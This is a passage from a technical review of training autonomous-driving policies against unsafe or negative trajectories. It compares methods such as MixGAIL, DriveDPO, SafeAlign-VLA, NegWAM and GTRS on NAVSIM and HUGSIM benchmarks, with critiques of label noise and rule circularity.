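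Lee, Kim and colleagues tested crash data more directly in *MixGAIL*, using the TORCS racing simulator and a small remote-controlled car. MixGAIL builds on GAIL, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the policy's driving from an expert's, and the policy is rewarded when that network classifies its driving as the expert's. The policy drives during training, so this isn't offline learning. MixGAIL adds a reward that is higher when the policy's state is closer to the expert's states than to those in recordings of crashes and skids. At one setting of the formula, the added reward is 0.67 for a state at distance 1 from the expert's and 3 from the crash recordings, and 0.33 with the distances swapped.

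Lee and colleagues gave GAIL and MixGAIL about the same total amount of data. In TORCS, GAIL received about 49,000 expert examples, while MixGAIL received about half as many, plus examples of bad driving from a partly trained policy. Over nine training runs, MixGAIL reached 95% of the expert's performance after an average of 2.65 million steps, compared with 3.66 million for GAIL. Final performance was similar. The gap in final performance was larger on the remote-controlled car, where MixGAIL scored 0.97 and GAIL scored 0.80 over four trials.

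In this experiment, examples of bad driving helped more than additional expert driving, and a few were enough. In a separate set of five runs per setting, policies learned at almost the same speed whether the dataset contained 20% or 50% bad driving.

MixGAIL's added reward depends on the car's state, which in TORCS includes its speed and angle to the track. Entering a corner too fast can therefore earn a low reward before the car hits anything. The policy also learns from the rewards that follow an action, so it can learn to steer away from a wall if doing so brings the car back to states like the expert's. However, Lee and colleagues found that the added reward slowed later learning unless they reduced its weight during training.

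### Filtered copying or learning from rewards

Learning from rewards has an advantage over filtering when the harm comes well after the mistake. Suppose a driver stays in a lane that is about to end, brakes hard at the last moment and forces their way into the next lane. A filter that deletes moments with a low time to collision removes the last few seconds but keeps the earlier decision to stay in the lane, which the policy will copy. Deleting the whole drive removes that decision along with all the good driving before it. A method that learns future costs, as OSIL does, can link the dangerous merge to the earlier decision and still use the rest of the drive. It needs recordings of similar situations in which other drivers moved over earlier to do this.

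If nearly all the recordings are good, there is little bad driving to compare them with, and filtered copying is the simpler choice. Offline reinforcement learning also has to estimate the consequences of actions that nobody took, and the policy may choose one of these actions because the estimate is too optimistic. Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bounds are another reason for caution because they apply even to learners that receive the true rewards.

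In MetaDrive, learning from guessed rewards gave almost the same return as copying safety-filtered data. The two reinforcement learning methods had much lower costs, but the filtered policy was already within the cost limit on eight of nine tasks. More accurate labels would probably have helped. When Burnwal and colleagues replaced OSIL's estimated costs with the true ones, the policy improved on the circling task and earned higher returns on the other two navigation tasks.

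### When deletion is the better choice

Wrong labels do much less harm when a developer uses them to delete data than when the flagged data become negative examples. Suppose 1% of 100,000 recorded moments are unsafe, and an automatic check flags 90% of these but also 5% of the good moments. It flags 900 unsafe moments and 4,950 good ones, so about 85% of the flagged moments show good driving. Deleting them removes 5% of the good data, which is a small loss in a large dataset. Using them as negative examples would train the policy against more than five times as many good moments as unsafe ones.

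Labeling errors do more damage if they cluster. For example, the false red-light violations that Dauner and colleagues found would teach a policy to avoid correct driving at junctions. Deleting the flagged examples could also do harm, because it could remove most of the examples from a particular type of junction.

OSIL is similarly sensitive. In the circling task, its performance fell as Burnwal and colleagues replaced 10%, 20% and 50% of the marked recordings with ordinary ones, although at 20% it still did better than the alternatives. It also got steadily worse as they cut the number of marked recordings from 50 to 20, 10 and 5. A few recordings of crashes can't cover every kind of bad driving. If all five show rear-end collisions, the policy may learn nothing about cutting in too closely.

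It also matters which behavior is marked as bad. When Burnwal and colleagues also marked recordings with poor task performance as bad, none of the methods learned a safe policy on either of the two tasks tested. There are many ways to perform poorly, and a small marked set can't cover them all. A driving developer who gives collisions and needless stops the same label could run into the same problem.

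Most crashes begin with ordinary driving, so good and bad recordings overlap. Lee and colleagues tested a version of MixGAIL that used the bad recordings to train the second network directly. When the same situation and action appeared in both kinds of recording, the two training signals conflicted, and training became unstable if the bad recordings had a high weight. Marking only the few seconds before a crash as bad, rather than the whole drive, should reduce this conflict, but someone then has to decide when the mistake began.

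Deletion is therefore the better choice if good driving is plentiful, the labels are unreliable, or there are too few bad examples to cover the main kinds of mistake. It loses the most when the data are scarce and the bad recordings contain recoveries, or when the policy keeps making an error that examples of good driving don't correct. A developer can also treat parts of a drive differently. If a driver drifts towards a parked car and then steers back, the developer can keep the return as an ordinary demonstration. The developer can use the drift as a negative example if a reliable check shows that the car was heading for a collision, and delete it if there is any doubt.

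## Training against unsafe trajectories close to the human's

Recordings of bad human driving contain few of the mistakes that a trained policy makes. To find examples closer to those mistakes, a developer can start from a safe recording and search for similar trajectories that would have been unsafe, called near-expert negatives. A computer can do this by simulating each candidate in the recorded scene and labeling it with a set of rules, but flaws in the rules can produce wrong labels.

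### Why a small deviation can be unsafe

Unsafe trajectories lie close to safe ones in most traffic scenes. Zhang and colleagues searched navtrain, NAVSIM's training set, for trajectories that were on average between 0.3 and 1 metre from the human's and scored zero under the benchmark's rules. They found at least one for 85.8% of the training samples, although the human trajectories in navtrain pass the collision, road-area and time-to-collision rules.

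*FeaXDrive2* (2026) varies the size of the car instead of its path. It lists 5,994 candidate scenes from navtrain that pass those three rules with the body of a Pacifica minivan but fail with a larger one. Making a car 20 centimetres wider removes as much room on each side as driving 10 centimetres closer to an obstacle, so a small error in these scenes could also make a safe plan unsafe.

An average distance also does not show where the error falls. A NAVSIM plan has eight positions. If seven match the human's exactly and the last is 2.4 metres too far ahead, the average distance is only 0.3 metres, but the last position may be inside the car in front. *RefineDrive* (2026) similarly says that a capable policy's failed plans may be reasonable except for one limited deviation.

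Unsafe examples far from the human's path change a trained policy much less than those close to it. A policy that has learned to imitate careful drivers already assigns almost no probability to swerving into oncoming traffic, so marking that as wrong hardly changes the policy. The policy is far more likely to pass a parked car half a metre too close.

### DriveDPO: rejecting the closest unsafe plan

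DriveDPO, which Shang and colleagues published in September 2025, takes its negatives from the policy's own output. The policy chooses from a fixed list of 8,192 trajectories, obtained by clustering human driving, and gives each one a probability. A first training stage moves these probabilities towards a target that combines each trajectory's closeness to the human's path with its PDMS. The second stage then works with pairs:

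1. Draw 1,024 trajectories from the policy's current distribution.
2. Take the one with the highest combined target value as the preferred trajectory.
3. Among those with a PDMS below 30, take the one closest to the human's path as the rejected trajectory.
4. Adjust the policy so that the preferred trajectory gains probability relative to the rejected one.

A plan counts as unsafe if it scores below 30. Hitting another road user or leaving the road gives a score of 0. A plan that fails only the time-to-collision (TTC) rule scores below 30 only if it also covers less than about a third of the reference planner's distance. Most near misses at normal speed therefore can't be used as rejected trajectories.

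Step 4 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers first used to train language models on pairs of better and worse answers. Its loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $a_w$ is the preferred trajectory, $a_l$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the probability under the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a fixed reference policy. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1.

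Suppose the reference policy gives a 10% probability to passing the parked car with half a metre to spare and 5% to a path that scrapes it. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training raises the safe pass to 20% and lowers the scrape to 1%, the bracket becomes log 2 + log 5 = 2.30, and the loss falls to 0.585. The push weakens as the gap between the two ratios grows. The policy also picks from a fixed list of paths, so training can't push it toward ever more extreme steering, as it can with Beck and colleagues' loss.

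The loss would also fall if both trajectories became less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability dropped by a larger factor. The lost probability could then go to a third trajectory outside the comparison. To limit such drift, Shang and colleagues penalise departures from the reference policy and continue to train with the first stage's loss.

They compared three ways of choosing the rejected trajectory on navtest:

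| Rejected trajectory | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first stage only) | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Lowest combined target value | 98.4 | 97.5 | 83.5 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
| Unsafe and closest to the preferred one | 98.1 | 98.2 | 84.3 | 94.2 | 89.7 |
| Unsafe and closest to the human's | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

The second and fourth rows show how much nearness helps, because both policies received preference training, and they differ by 0.7 points. The paper's text gives 1.2, which is the gap to the policy without preference training. The easy negatives already produced most of the gain in collisions and TTC, and the near ones mainly improved road keeping and progress. Shang and colleagues report one score for each variant, and TransFuser, whose image and LiDAR network DriveDPO uses, varied by 1.1 points between training runs. The ranking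 of the methods is therefore plausible but could change with another random seed.

The first stage made a much larger difference. The same kind of policy scored 82.5 when its only target was the human's path, and 88.8 when PDMS was added to the target. With PDMS alone, it scored 87.2 and had a worse collision score than with imitation alone (95.3 against 97.6), which Shang and colleagues attribute to aggressive driving.

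A closed-loop test on Bench2Drive adds little evidence. DriveDPO completed 30.62% of 220 simulated routes without a violation, about one route more than TCP, the best of the four other policies, which completed 30.00%. Shang and colleagues did not test a version of DriveDPO without the negatives on this benchmark.

### SafeAlign-VLA: is a third of human driving unsafe?

Tian and colleagues look for negatives for SafeAlign-VLA (May 2026) in the human recordings themselves. SafeAlign-VLA is a vision-language-action model, in which a language model reads the camera images, writes out its reasoning and produces a trajectory. They mark a recording as negative if its time to collision (TTC) falls below 2 seconds at any point in the next four seconds, which applies to about 35,000 of navtrain's roughly 103,000 samples.

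It is very unlikely that a third of these recordings show unsafe driving. None of them fails NAVSIM's own TTC rule, which has a limit of 0.9 seconds, so all 35,000 trajectories count as safe in the benchmark Tian and colleagues use for testing.

The 2-second limit also catches ordinary good driving. Suppose a driver brakes smoothly at 2 metres per second squared and stops 2 metres behind a stationary queue. At speed v, the remaining gap is v²/4 + 2 metres, so the TTC is

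$$\frac{v}{4}+\frac{2}{v}$$

seconds. It drops below 2 when the car has slowed to 6.8 metres per second, and reaches its lowest value, 1.4, at 2.8 metres per second. To avoid the negative label, the driver would have to brake no harder than 1 metre per second squared all the way. Meanwhile, a driver who follows 2 metres behind another car on a motorway at exactly the same speed has an infinite TTC and gets a positive label.

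Tian and colleagues base the threshold on the protocols for forward collision warnings. A warning has to come while the driver still has time to brake, so a TTC of 2 seconds is better understood as a moment that calls for attention. Some of the 35,000 drivers probably did react too late, but the label doesn't separate them from the rest. Navtrain also leaves out the easiest moments, so the label's share of navtrain, a third, can't be taken as its share of all driving.

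The effect of a wrong label depends on how training uses it. Tian and colleagues pair each negative with a safer alternative that follows the centre of the lane. They vary its acceleration over two successive phases and keep the version with the highest PDMS. The alternative can brake earlier or wait, but it can't swing wider around a parked car.

Training then has two stages. In the first, the prompt contains the negative trajectory and a written analysis of what went wrong and how much to change, and the model learns to output the alternative trajectory. Half of the examples are ordinary driving. The loss in this stage doesn't push the model away from any trajectory.

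The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model generates six trajectories for a scene, and the algorithm compares their rewards. The human's negative and the constructed alternative join the six as reference points. PDMS has half the weight in the reward, and the rest favours trajectories that stay far from the negative and end near the alternative's endpoint. If a trajectory's reward is above the average, the loss pulls it towards the alternative. If the reward is below the average, the loss pushes the trajectory away from the negative until it is a set distance away.

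Tian and colleagues added these parts one at a time:

| Training | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 98.2 | 97.0 | 81.1 | 95.2 | 87.8 |
| With negatives and corrections | 98.8 | 96.8 | 80.4 | 98.4 | 88.3 |
| With standard reinforcement learning as well | 98.4 | 97.2 | 81.6 | 96.1 | 88.5 |
| Full method | 98.6 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 98.1 | 89.1 |

The negatives and corrections clearly increased the policy's time to collision (TTC) but slightly reduced its progress. That reduction is expected when labels treat normal braking as a mistake. Standard reinforcement learning then recovered the progress but lost most of the TTC gain, and adding the two reference points restored that gain. A version with the reference points but without a further self-correction step scored 97.8 on TTC and 88.9 overall.

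However, the study doesn't show that training on the negatives was necessary. Tian and colleagues could have replaced the 35,000 human trajectories with the more cautious alternatives and trained on the resulting dataset by ordinary behavioural cloning. If that had raised the TTC score as much, the benefit would have come from better demonstrations. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the bad reference point from that of the good one, because the two always appear together.

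Tian and colleagues also tested the model on DeepAccident, a set of simulated accident scenes. Its plans collided in 3.36% of cases, compared with 5.13% for Qwen2.5-VL, the language model it builds on. This comparison also lacks a version trained without the negatives.

### NegWAM: keeping a set distance from failures

BeyondDrive, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, is a direct forerunner of NegWAM, from November 2026. According to Zhang and colleagues, BeyondDrive generates trajectories, keeps those that are unsafe and close to the expert's, and trains the policy with a loss that pushes its plans away from them. NegWAM applies this idea to a world-action model, a network that predicts future camera images as well as the car's own trajectory. *ReWorld* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also trains such a model against close, low-scoring trajectories. The model's PDMS rose from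 89.1 to 90.4, but this includes the effect of two other training changes.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't easily take negatives from the policy's own output as DriveDPO does. When they generated eight trajectories for the same scene, these were on average only 2 centimetres apart. They searched an existing list instead:

1. Start from about 16,000 four-second trajectories.
2. For each training scene, keep those that are on average less than 1 metre from the human's.
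3. Simulate them among the recorded traffic and keep those with an EPDMS of zero.
4. Drop any that are closer than 0.3 metres to the human's.
5. Each time training reaches the scene, draw up to 16 of the remaining trajectories at random.

If a trajectory narrowly misses a pedestrian and fails only the time-to-collision (TTC) rule, it keeps some points and never becomes a negative. Most negatives are also not extremely close to the human's path, with a median distance of 0.80 metres and only about 9% within half a metre.

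The first of the two added losses is

$$L=\max(0,\;0.9a-d)$$

where a is the distance from the negative to the human's trajectory, and d is the distance from the negative to the policy's plan. Suppose a negative scrapes the parked car and lies 0.8 metres from the human's path, and the policy's plan is 0.5 metres from that negative. The loss is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, so training pushes the plan away. The push stops when the distance reaches 0.72 metres.

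If the policy matches the human exactly, d is 0.8 and the loss is zero, so the penalty doesn't conflict with imitation at the human's own path. A fixed margin of 1 metre would conflict, because it would penalise a plan that already matched the human's. A fixed margin of 0.3 metres would not penalise the plan in the example. Scaling the margin to each negative avoids both problems, and because the penalty stops at the margin, the policy can't keep lowering the loss by moving further from the negative.

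The formula contains a distance but no direction, so a plan can reduce the loss by moving towards the human's path, moving past it, or slowing down. Only the imitation loss, which stays on throughout, indicates which of these is right. *RefineDrive* gives the policy more explicit guidance. When a plan leaves the road, it finds the first moment this happens and on which side. It then looks for a small correction among recorded human trajectories and rechecks each one in the current scene, because a path that was safe where it was recorded may not be safe here.

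NegWAM's second loss uses the same negatives for a ranking task. The network receives the current camera image together with the human's trajectory and several negatives, and learns to score the human's highest. The planning part of the network can't read these extra inputs, so Zhang and colleagues can remove them after training. The whole second stage takes 8 GPU-hours, compared with 88 for the base policy, and hardly changes the finished policy's planning time.

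To illustrate what the ranking taught the network, Zhang and colleagues paired three trajectories with three scenes from Boston, Pittsburgh and one-north, a district of Singapore. The network gave positive scores to the three matching pairs and negative scores to all the others. This is much easier than rejecting a trajectory that is 60 centimetres too far to the right, because a trajectory from another city may not even bend the same way.

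### Fewer road departures, but not fewer collisions

On navhard, NAVSIM's harder test set, both losses improved the policy. All the trained versions started from the same base.

| Training | EPDMS |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 37.7 |
| Same extra training, no negatives | 38.2 |
| Push away from negatives | 39.1 |
| Rank negatives below the human's trajectory | 38.8 |
| Both | 40.4 |

The second row is a control that the other two methods lack. It shows that longer training accounted for 0.5 of the 2.7 points and the negatives for the other 2.2.

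The scores for individual rules show which rules account for the gain. Zhang and colleagues report these scores for DriveWAM, the earlier model whose design and training they follow. Its total score is also 37.7.

| Test | Rule | DriveWAM | NegWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| navhard, real scenes | Collision (NC) | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| | Road area (DAC) | 88.7 | 94.4 |
| | TTC | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| navhard, displaced views | Collision (NC) | 79.5 | 79.2 |
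| | Road area (DAC) | 75.8 | 78.0 |
| | TTC | 75.7 | 75.3 |
| navtest | Collision (NC) | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| | Road area (DAC) | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| | TTC | 97.7 | 97.5 |

In navhard's real scenes, the share of plans that left the road fell from 11.3% to 5.6%. Collision scores did not improve on any of the three tests. They were already near the maximum on navtest, but had plenty of room to improve in the displaced views.

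Whether a plan hits a moving car depends on timing as well as position, whereas whether it crosses a kerb depends only on position. Two plans can follow the same line through a junction half a second apart, with only one hitting the crossing car. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measures closeness in space and not the risk of an interaction. They also give every failure the same label. If most of the mined trajectories left the road, the policy would have had few collisions to learn from, but they don't report how many there were of each kind.

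The other two methods fit this explanation. In DriveDPO, choosing negatives closer to the human's trajectory improved road keeping more than it reduced collisions. SafeAlign-VLA defined its negatives by TTC, and its TTC score rose by 3 points while its road-area score didn't improve. Policies seem to get better at avoiding the kinds of failure shown in their negatives.

BeyondDrive is a partial exception. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it on their own network with its original negatives, and it scored 38.8 on navhard, below NegWAM. But in the displaced views, its collision score was 81.2 and its TTC score 77.7, both about 2 points above DriveWAM's. This suggests that near-expert negatives can reduce collisions if developers choose them differently, though it is only one comparison.

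Searching for negatives only near the human's trajectory covers small errors in carrying out the right manoeuvre but leaves out the choice of a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues show a scene in which the human overtakes a stopped car on the left. NegWAM drives straight into the car, while DriveWAM slows down and avoids the collision. A path straight into the car is probably more than a metre from the human's on average, which would have made it ineligible as a negative. NegWAM does better in another scene, where someone opens the door of a parked car. It moves further out, while DriveWAM passes close by.

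### Training and testing with the same rules

All three methods use the benchmark's rules both to decide what is safe during training and to test the result. DriveDPO rejects trajectories with a low PDMS and reports PDMS. SafeAlign-VLA uses PDMS to choose its alternatives and as half of its reward. NegWAM mines examples with EPDMS and reports EPDMS. A policy trained away from plans that break a rule will very likely break that rule less often in the test.

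The gains are still meaningful despite this circularity. The test scenes are new to the policy, so it can't have memorised which plans fail there. Staying on the road is also part of driving safely, regardless of who wrote the rule, so a policy that leaves the road half as often in unfamiliar scenes has learned something useful.

The objection matters most where the rules don't match real safety. For example, a pass with one centimetre to spare isn't a negative in training and loses no points in the test. The recorded traffic that Zhang and colleagues used for mining also doesn't react to the car, so some of the "collisions" may be situations in which a real driver would have braked. A policy could learn all of these quirks and its score would only go up. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that PDMS can't capture every risk. Circularity also biases comparisons against policies that only imitate,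 because they were never trained on the rules directly.

A second problem for NegWAM is that NAVSIM's second version has no separate validation set. Zhang and colleagues report testing three learning rates, and three weights for each of the two losses, on navhard itself. The published setting scored 40.4, and the six alternatives scored between 39.0 and 39.8, averaging 39.3.

If the best setting came out ahead partly by chance on navhard's 450 scenes, its score of 40.4 is too high an estimate. But all six alternatives also beat the policy with extra training and no negatives, which scored 38.2. Their average gain of 1.1 points is a more cautious estimate of the benefit than the best setting's 2.2. Zhang and colleagues also trained NegWAM with three random seeds, and its average score stayed above the control's at every stage from 10,000 to 30,000 steps, although the control was a single run.

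Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. *GuideFlow* (2025) reports 43.0 on navhard, which would put it ahead of NegWAM, but the same method gets 27.1 in Zhang and colleagues' table, which uses corrected scoring. Even under the corrected scoring, a system that lets an external scorer choose among its trajectories beats NegWAM on navhard, with 55.5.

### What HUGSIM adds

A test with different scenes and different scoring would best address the circularity objection, and HUGSIM is partly such a test. Zhang and colleagues did not train on HUGSIM, and the policy's decisions there affect the situations it faces later. The HD-Score in the table combines the share of the route completed with the results of safety and comfort checks at each step.

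| Difficulty | DriveWAM | NegWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64.0 | 81.7 |
| Medium | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Hard | 16.1 | 14.2 |
| Extreme | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Overall | 27.2 | 30.6 |

The overall score is the plain average of the four levels, and the whole improvement comes from the easy level. Across the other three, the average falls from 14.9 to 13.6. On hard scenes, the score drops from 16.1 to 14.2, about 12%, and the share of the route completed also falls, though Zhang and colleagues describe the result as nearly unchanged. UniAD, an older policy that learns by imitation, scores higher than NegWAM on all three of the harder levels, but the two differ in too many ways for a fair comparison.

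This is awkward for a method meant to help in dangerous situations. The results in easy scenes do show that what NegWAM learned carries over to a simulator it wasn't trained on, and better road keeping may be enough in those scenes. In harder scenes, the car has to deal with other road users, and NegWAM had already failed to improve collision scores on NAVSIM.

HUGSIM also removes only some of the circularity. Its scenes and simulation differ from NAVSIM's, but its score, much like NAVSIM's, multiplies collision and road-area checks and adds TTC and comfort. It can show that the policy follows those rules in new surroundings, but not whether the rules leave out something important. Zhang and colleagues also didn't use HUGSIM to test the policy that had extra training but no negatives, so some of the gain on easy scenes may have come from the longer training.

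## Scoring every candidate trajectory

Zhang and colleagues found NegWAM's negatives by searching a list of trajectories that researchers at NVIDIA and Fudan University built for another planner, GTRS. NegWAM uses only the failures close to the human's path. GTRS and its predecessor, Hydra-MDP, learn from the whole list. They grade every trajectory in every training scene, which is about as close as current methods come to full supervision. The car then follows the trajectory with the best predicted grades.

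### Building and grading the list

*Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) prepared its list of candidate trajectories and their grades before training, much as *FlowR2A* did later. It clustered recorded human trajectories into a list of 4,096 or 8,192, simulated each one in every training scene and stored a separate grade for each NAVSIM rule. With 8,192 trajectories and navtrain's roughly 103,000 samples, this amounts to about 844 million simulated drives. The recordings contain one human trajectory per sample. The grades don't depend on the policy, so a developer can compute them once and reuse them for other networks.

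The network reads camera and LiDAR data and gives each trajectory on the list several scores. One of them measures resemblance to the human's driving, and its target for trajectory $i$ is

$$y_i=\frac{e^{-(\hat{T}-T_i)^2}}{\sum_j e^{-(\hat{T}-T_j)^2}}$$

where $\hat{T}$ is the human's trajectory and $T_i$ the one on the list. If the list held only three trajectories, at squared distances of 0, 1 and 4 from the human's, their targets would be 72%, 27% and 1%. Like squared error, this target can give a path that scrapes a parked car the same value as one that swings wide of it.

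The rule grades separate the two. Each rule has its own predicted score $S$ between 0 and 1, and training pulls it towards the simulated grade $\hat{S}$ with the loss

$$-\hat{S}\log S-(1-\hat{S})\log(1-S)$$

Suppose the network gives the scraping path a score of 0.9 on the collision rule. The simulated grade is 0, so the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30. The loss falls to 0.11 if the network lowers the score to 0.1.

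On the road there is no simulator to consult, so the car relies on the predicted scores. It takes the trajectory with the highest value of

$$w_1\log S^{im}+w_2\log S^{NC}+w_3\log S^{DAC}+w_4\log\left(5S^{TTC}+2S^{C}+5S^{EP}\right)$$

where $S^{im}$ is the imitation score and the others are predictions for the NAVSIM rules. If $w_2$, $w_3$ and $w_4$ are all 1, this is the logarithm of a predicted PDMS (up to a constant) plus a bonus for driving like a human. Li, Wang and colleagues searched for the best weights. The imitation weight $w_1$ typically ended up between 0.01 and 0.1, and $w_4$ between 1 and 10, so the rules largely decide the choice.

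### What the grades add to imitation

The Hydra-MDP experiments include a fairly direct comparison with imitation alone. All the versions below use the same 8,192 trajectories, image and LiDAR network, and imitation loss.

| Training | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 97.2 | 89.1 | 76.0 | 91.6 | 80.9 |
| With one overall grade | 97.5 | 88.9 | 74.8 | 92.5 | 80.2 |
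| With a grade for each rule | 97.9 | 91.7 | 77.6 | 92.9 | 83.0 |
| The same, with tuned weights | 98.1 | 96.1 | 77.8 | 93.9 | 85.7 |
| The same, with progress grades as well | 98.3 | 96.0 | 78.7 | 94.6 | 86.5 |

Separate grades improved every safety score, but a single overall grade made the policy slightly worse than imitation alone. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the irregular distribution of the overall score. The network also gets the same overall grade of 0 whether the trajectory hit a cyclist or put one wheel over the kerb.

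Tuning the weights produced 2.7 of the 5.6 points gained, but it changes only how the car chooses a trajectory, not what the network learns. The paper doesn't say which data the weights were tuned on. If it was the test set, part of that gain is an artefact. The 2.1 points from adding the grades are better evidence for full supervision, although they come from single training runs.

Another result suggests that the grades have to be part of training. Li, Wang and colleagues took the imitation-only network with 4,096 trajectories and, during driving, applied a hand-written penalty based on the objects the car had detected. This raised the score only from 79.7 to 79.9, whereas training on the grades raised it to 82.6. So this case doesn't seem to match Foster and colleagues' constructed problem, in which grades on recorded scenes brought no advantage.

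### Choosing among new trajectories

A fixed list may not contain the manoeuvre a scene needs. If passing a parked car safely requires a shift of 1.3 metres and the nearest entries shift by 0.9 and 1.8, the network can only choose between a tight pass and an unnecessarily wide one. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) makes the list much denser by storing paths and speed profiles separately and combining them, so 1,000 paths and 200 speed profiles, for example, would yield 200,000 trajectories. The network first scores paths and speed profiles separately, then fully scores only the combinations of the best ones.

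GTRS adds trajectories that a second network generates for the current scene. In *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) train the scorer on a list of 16,384 trajectories and randomly hide half of them in each batch, so that it doesn't depend too much on a particular set. They train the generator by imitation alone. During driving, the generator proposes 100 trajectories, and the scorer chooses among these and a shorter list of 8,192.

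Their tests on navhard show how much each part contributes:

| Candidates when driving | Real scenes | Displaced views | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 generated, chosen at random | 60.9 | 40.8 | 25.6 |
| 100 generated, chosen by the scorer | 76.6 | 48.6 | 36.7 |
| List of 16,384 | 78.1 | 50.2 | 39.7 |
| List of 16,384 and 100 generated | 77.4 | 52.7 | 40.8 |
| List of 8,192 and 100 generated | 71.8 | 57.3 | 42.0 |
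| The same, half the list hidden in training | 73.1 | 59.0 | 43.4 |

The scorer had never trained on generated trajectories, yet using it instead of a random choice added 11.1 points. What it learned from the list evidently applies to trajectories outside the list. But the scorer also uses its own, different image network, so some of the gain may come from better vision rather than the grades.

### DriveFuture with and without a scorer

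*DriveFuture* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement. Its policy predicts a compact representation of the scene a short time ahead and uses it to generate trajectories. The policy scores 34.6 on navhard by itself and 55.5 when GTRS-Dense, one of the GTRS scorers, chooses among 100 of its proposals. The higher score put the combined system at the top of the navhard leaderboard in April 2026.

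The individual scores show where the 20.9 points come from. Those for the policy without the scorer appear in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

| Test | Rule | Without scorer | With scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scenes | Collision (NC) | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| | Road area (DAC) | 87.8 | 99.8 |
| | Progress (EP) | 83.1 | 85.7 |
| | Consistency of plans (EC) | 76.9 | 66.2 |
| Displaced views | Collision (NC) | 82.3 | 90.6 |
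| | Road area (DAC) | 78.8 | 87.5 |
| | Progress (EP) | 83.6 | 84.6 |
| | Consistency of plans (EC) | 75.9 | 45.6 |

In the displaced views, the shortfall on the collision rule fell from 17.7 points to 9.4, whereas NegWAM's training on near-expert negatives left collisions there about the same. The car also made slightly more progress, so it didn't gain safety by driving less, but its successive plans agreed with each other much less often.

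However, this comparison changes several things at once. The scorer adds another image network, training on thousands of graded trajectories per scene, and a choice among 100 proposals. To isolate the effect of the grades, a control could use a scorer of the same size, trained only to recognise human driving, to choose among the same 100 proposals. If the score with this control were 45, the grades would account for only about half of the gain.

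The result is also weak evidence of how good DriveFuture's own proposals are. GTRS-Dense, with its own list and generator, had already scored between 41.7 and 45.3 depending on its image network, though possibly under an earlier version of the scoring code. Hong and colleagues credit the benchmark results to planning with a predicted future, but in their tests without the scorer, this raised the score only from 30.9 to 34.6. As with the methods that mine negatives, the scorer learns from the same rules used to compute the test result.

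### The case for grading everything

Grading the whole list covers unsafe choices that a search near the human's path can miss, such as NegWAM's path straight into a stopped car. A long list usually contains such a path, and the simulator gives it a collision grade of 0. The list also includes the alternatives, so the network learns that braking behind the car is safe and that overtaking it is better.

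This doesn't require a real crash, because every trajectory on the list comes from ordinary human driving. A trajectory becomes dangerous only when the simulator places it in a scene it doesn't fit. For example, a smooth left turn recorded at an empty junction becomes a collision when there is an oncoming lorry.

The grades also provide a dense training signal, identifying which rule each of 8,192 options would break, whereas a driver's takeover indicates only that something went wrong in the last few seconds. Because the list is the same in every scene, the same path can succeed in one scene and fail in another, which forces the network to account for how the scenes differ.

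### Where rule-based grades go wrong

The rules don't measure risk well, even when the simulation is accurate. Standing still rarely causes a collision, so a stationary car on a clear road gets full marks for safety and comfort and loses only those for progress. Its PDMS is (0 + 5 + 2)/12, or 58.3 out of 100. A car that covers the full distance but has a near miss gets the same score, (5 + 0 + 2)/12, although most people would call its driving dangerous and the stationary car useless.

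The rules can also make the car too bold when it is unsure. In the earlier example, passing a parked car scored 91.7 and waiting behind it scored 66.7. A collision scores 0, so passing has the higher expected score as long as the chance of a collision is below 27% (1 − 66.7/91.7). A competent driver would not take a risk close to that limit to save a few seconds. The selection formula in Hydra-MDP has the same break-even point if $w_2$ and $w_4$ are both 1 and the small imitation term is left out. Those are the most cautious values in the ranges that Li, Wang and colleagues report, so other weights in those ranges would raise the break-even point.

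A developer can fix this by giving collisions more weight, but then the car may hardly move. ZTRS, a planner that learns from grades without imitation, scores 48.1 on navhard in Hong and colleagues' comparison. Its progress is 66.7 in the real scenes and 63.6 in the displaced views. Latent TransFuser, which only imitates, reaches 84.1 and 85.1 but collides and leaves the road far more often. GTRS-Dense also makes less progress than Latent TransFuser. Some of this lost progress is justified, because a car that drives through others still gets credit for the distance. DriveFuture's results show that a scorer doesn't have to slow the car down, at least when a policy trained on human driving supplies the proposals.

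Because the recorded traffic doesn't react, a normal merge can also get a collision grade of 0 if it relies on the driver behind slowing down a little. Needless hard braking can wrongly keep its full collision grade, because the rules generally don't hold the car at fault when the recorded vehicle behind runs into it.

These errors grow with a trajectory's distance from the human's path, because the other drivers were reacting to that path. Most candidates are far from it, so full supervision adds most of its labels where the replayed traffic is least reliable. Many of these labels are still correct, because a path through a wall or a parked lorry is bad however other drivers react. The doubtful labels are mainly for merges, gaps in oncoming traffic, and other situations where drivers negotiate with each other.

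The simulator also has the true position of every recorded road user, now and up to four seconds ahead, which the car lacks. Suppose a child steps out from behind a van two seconds after the policy plans. The simulator gives every fast pass a collision grade of 0, although the camera image does not show the child.

Such labels are valid, because over many scenes they teach the network how often a van hides someone. But if one van in a thousand does, the collision score for a fast pass will settle at about 0.999, which lowers the result of the selection formula by only 0.001. Raising progress from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.32, so the car will still speed past the van even if the network has learned the risk correctly.

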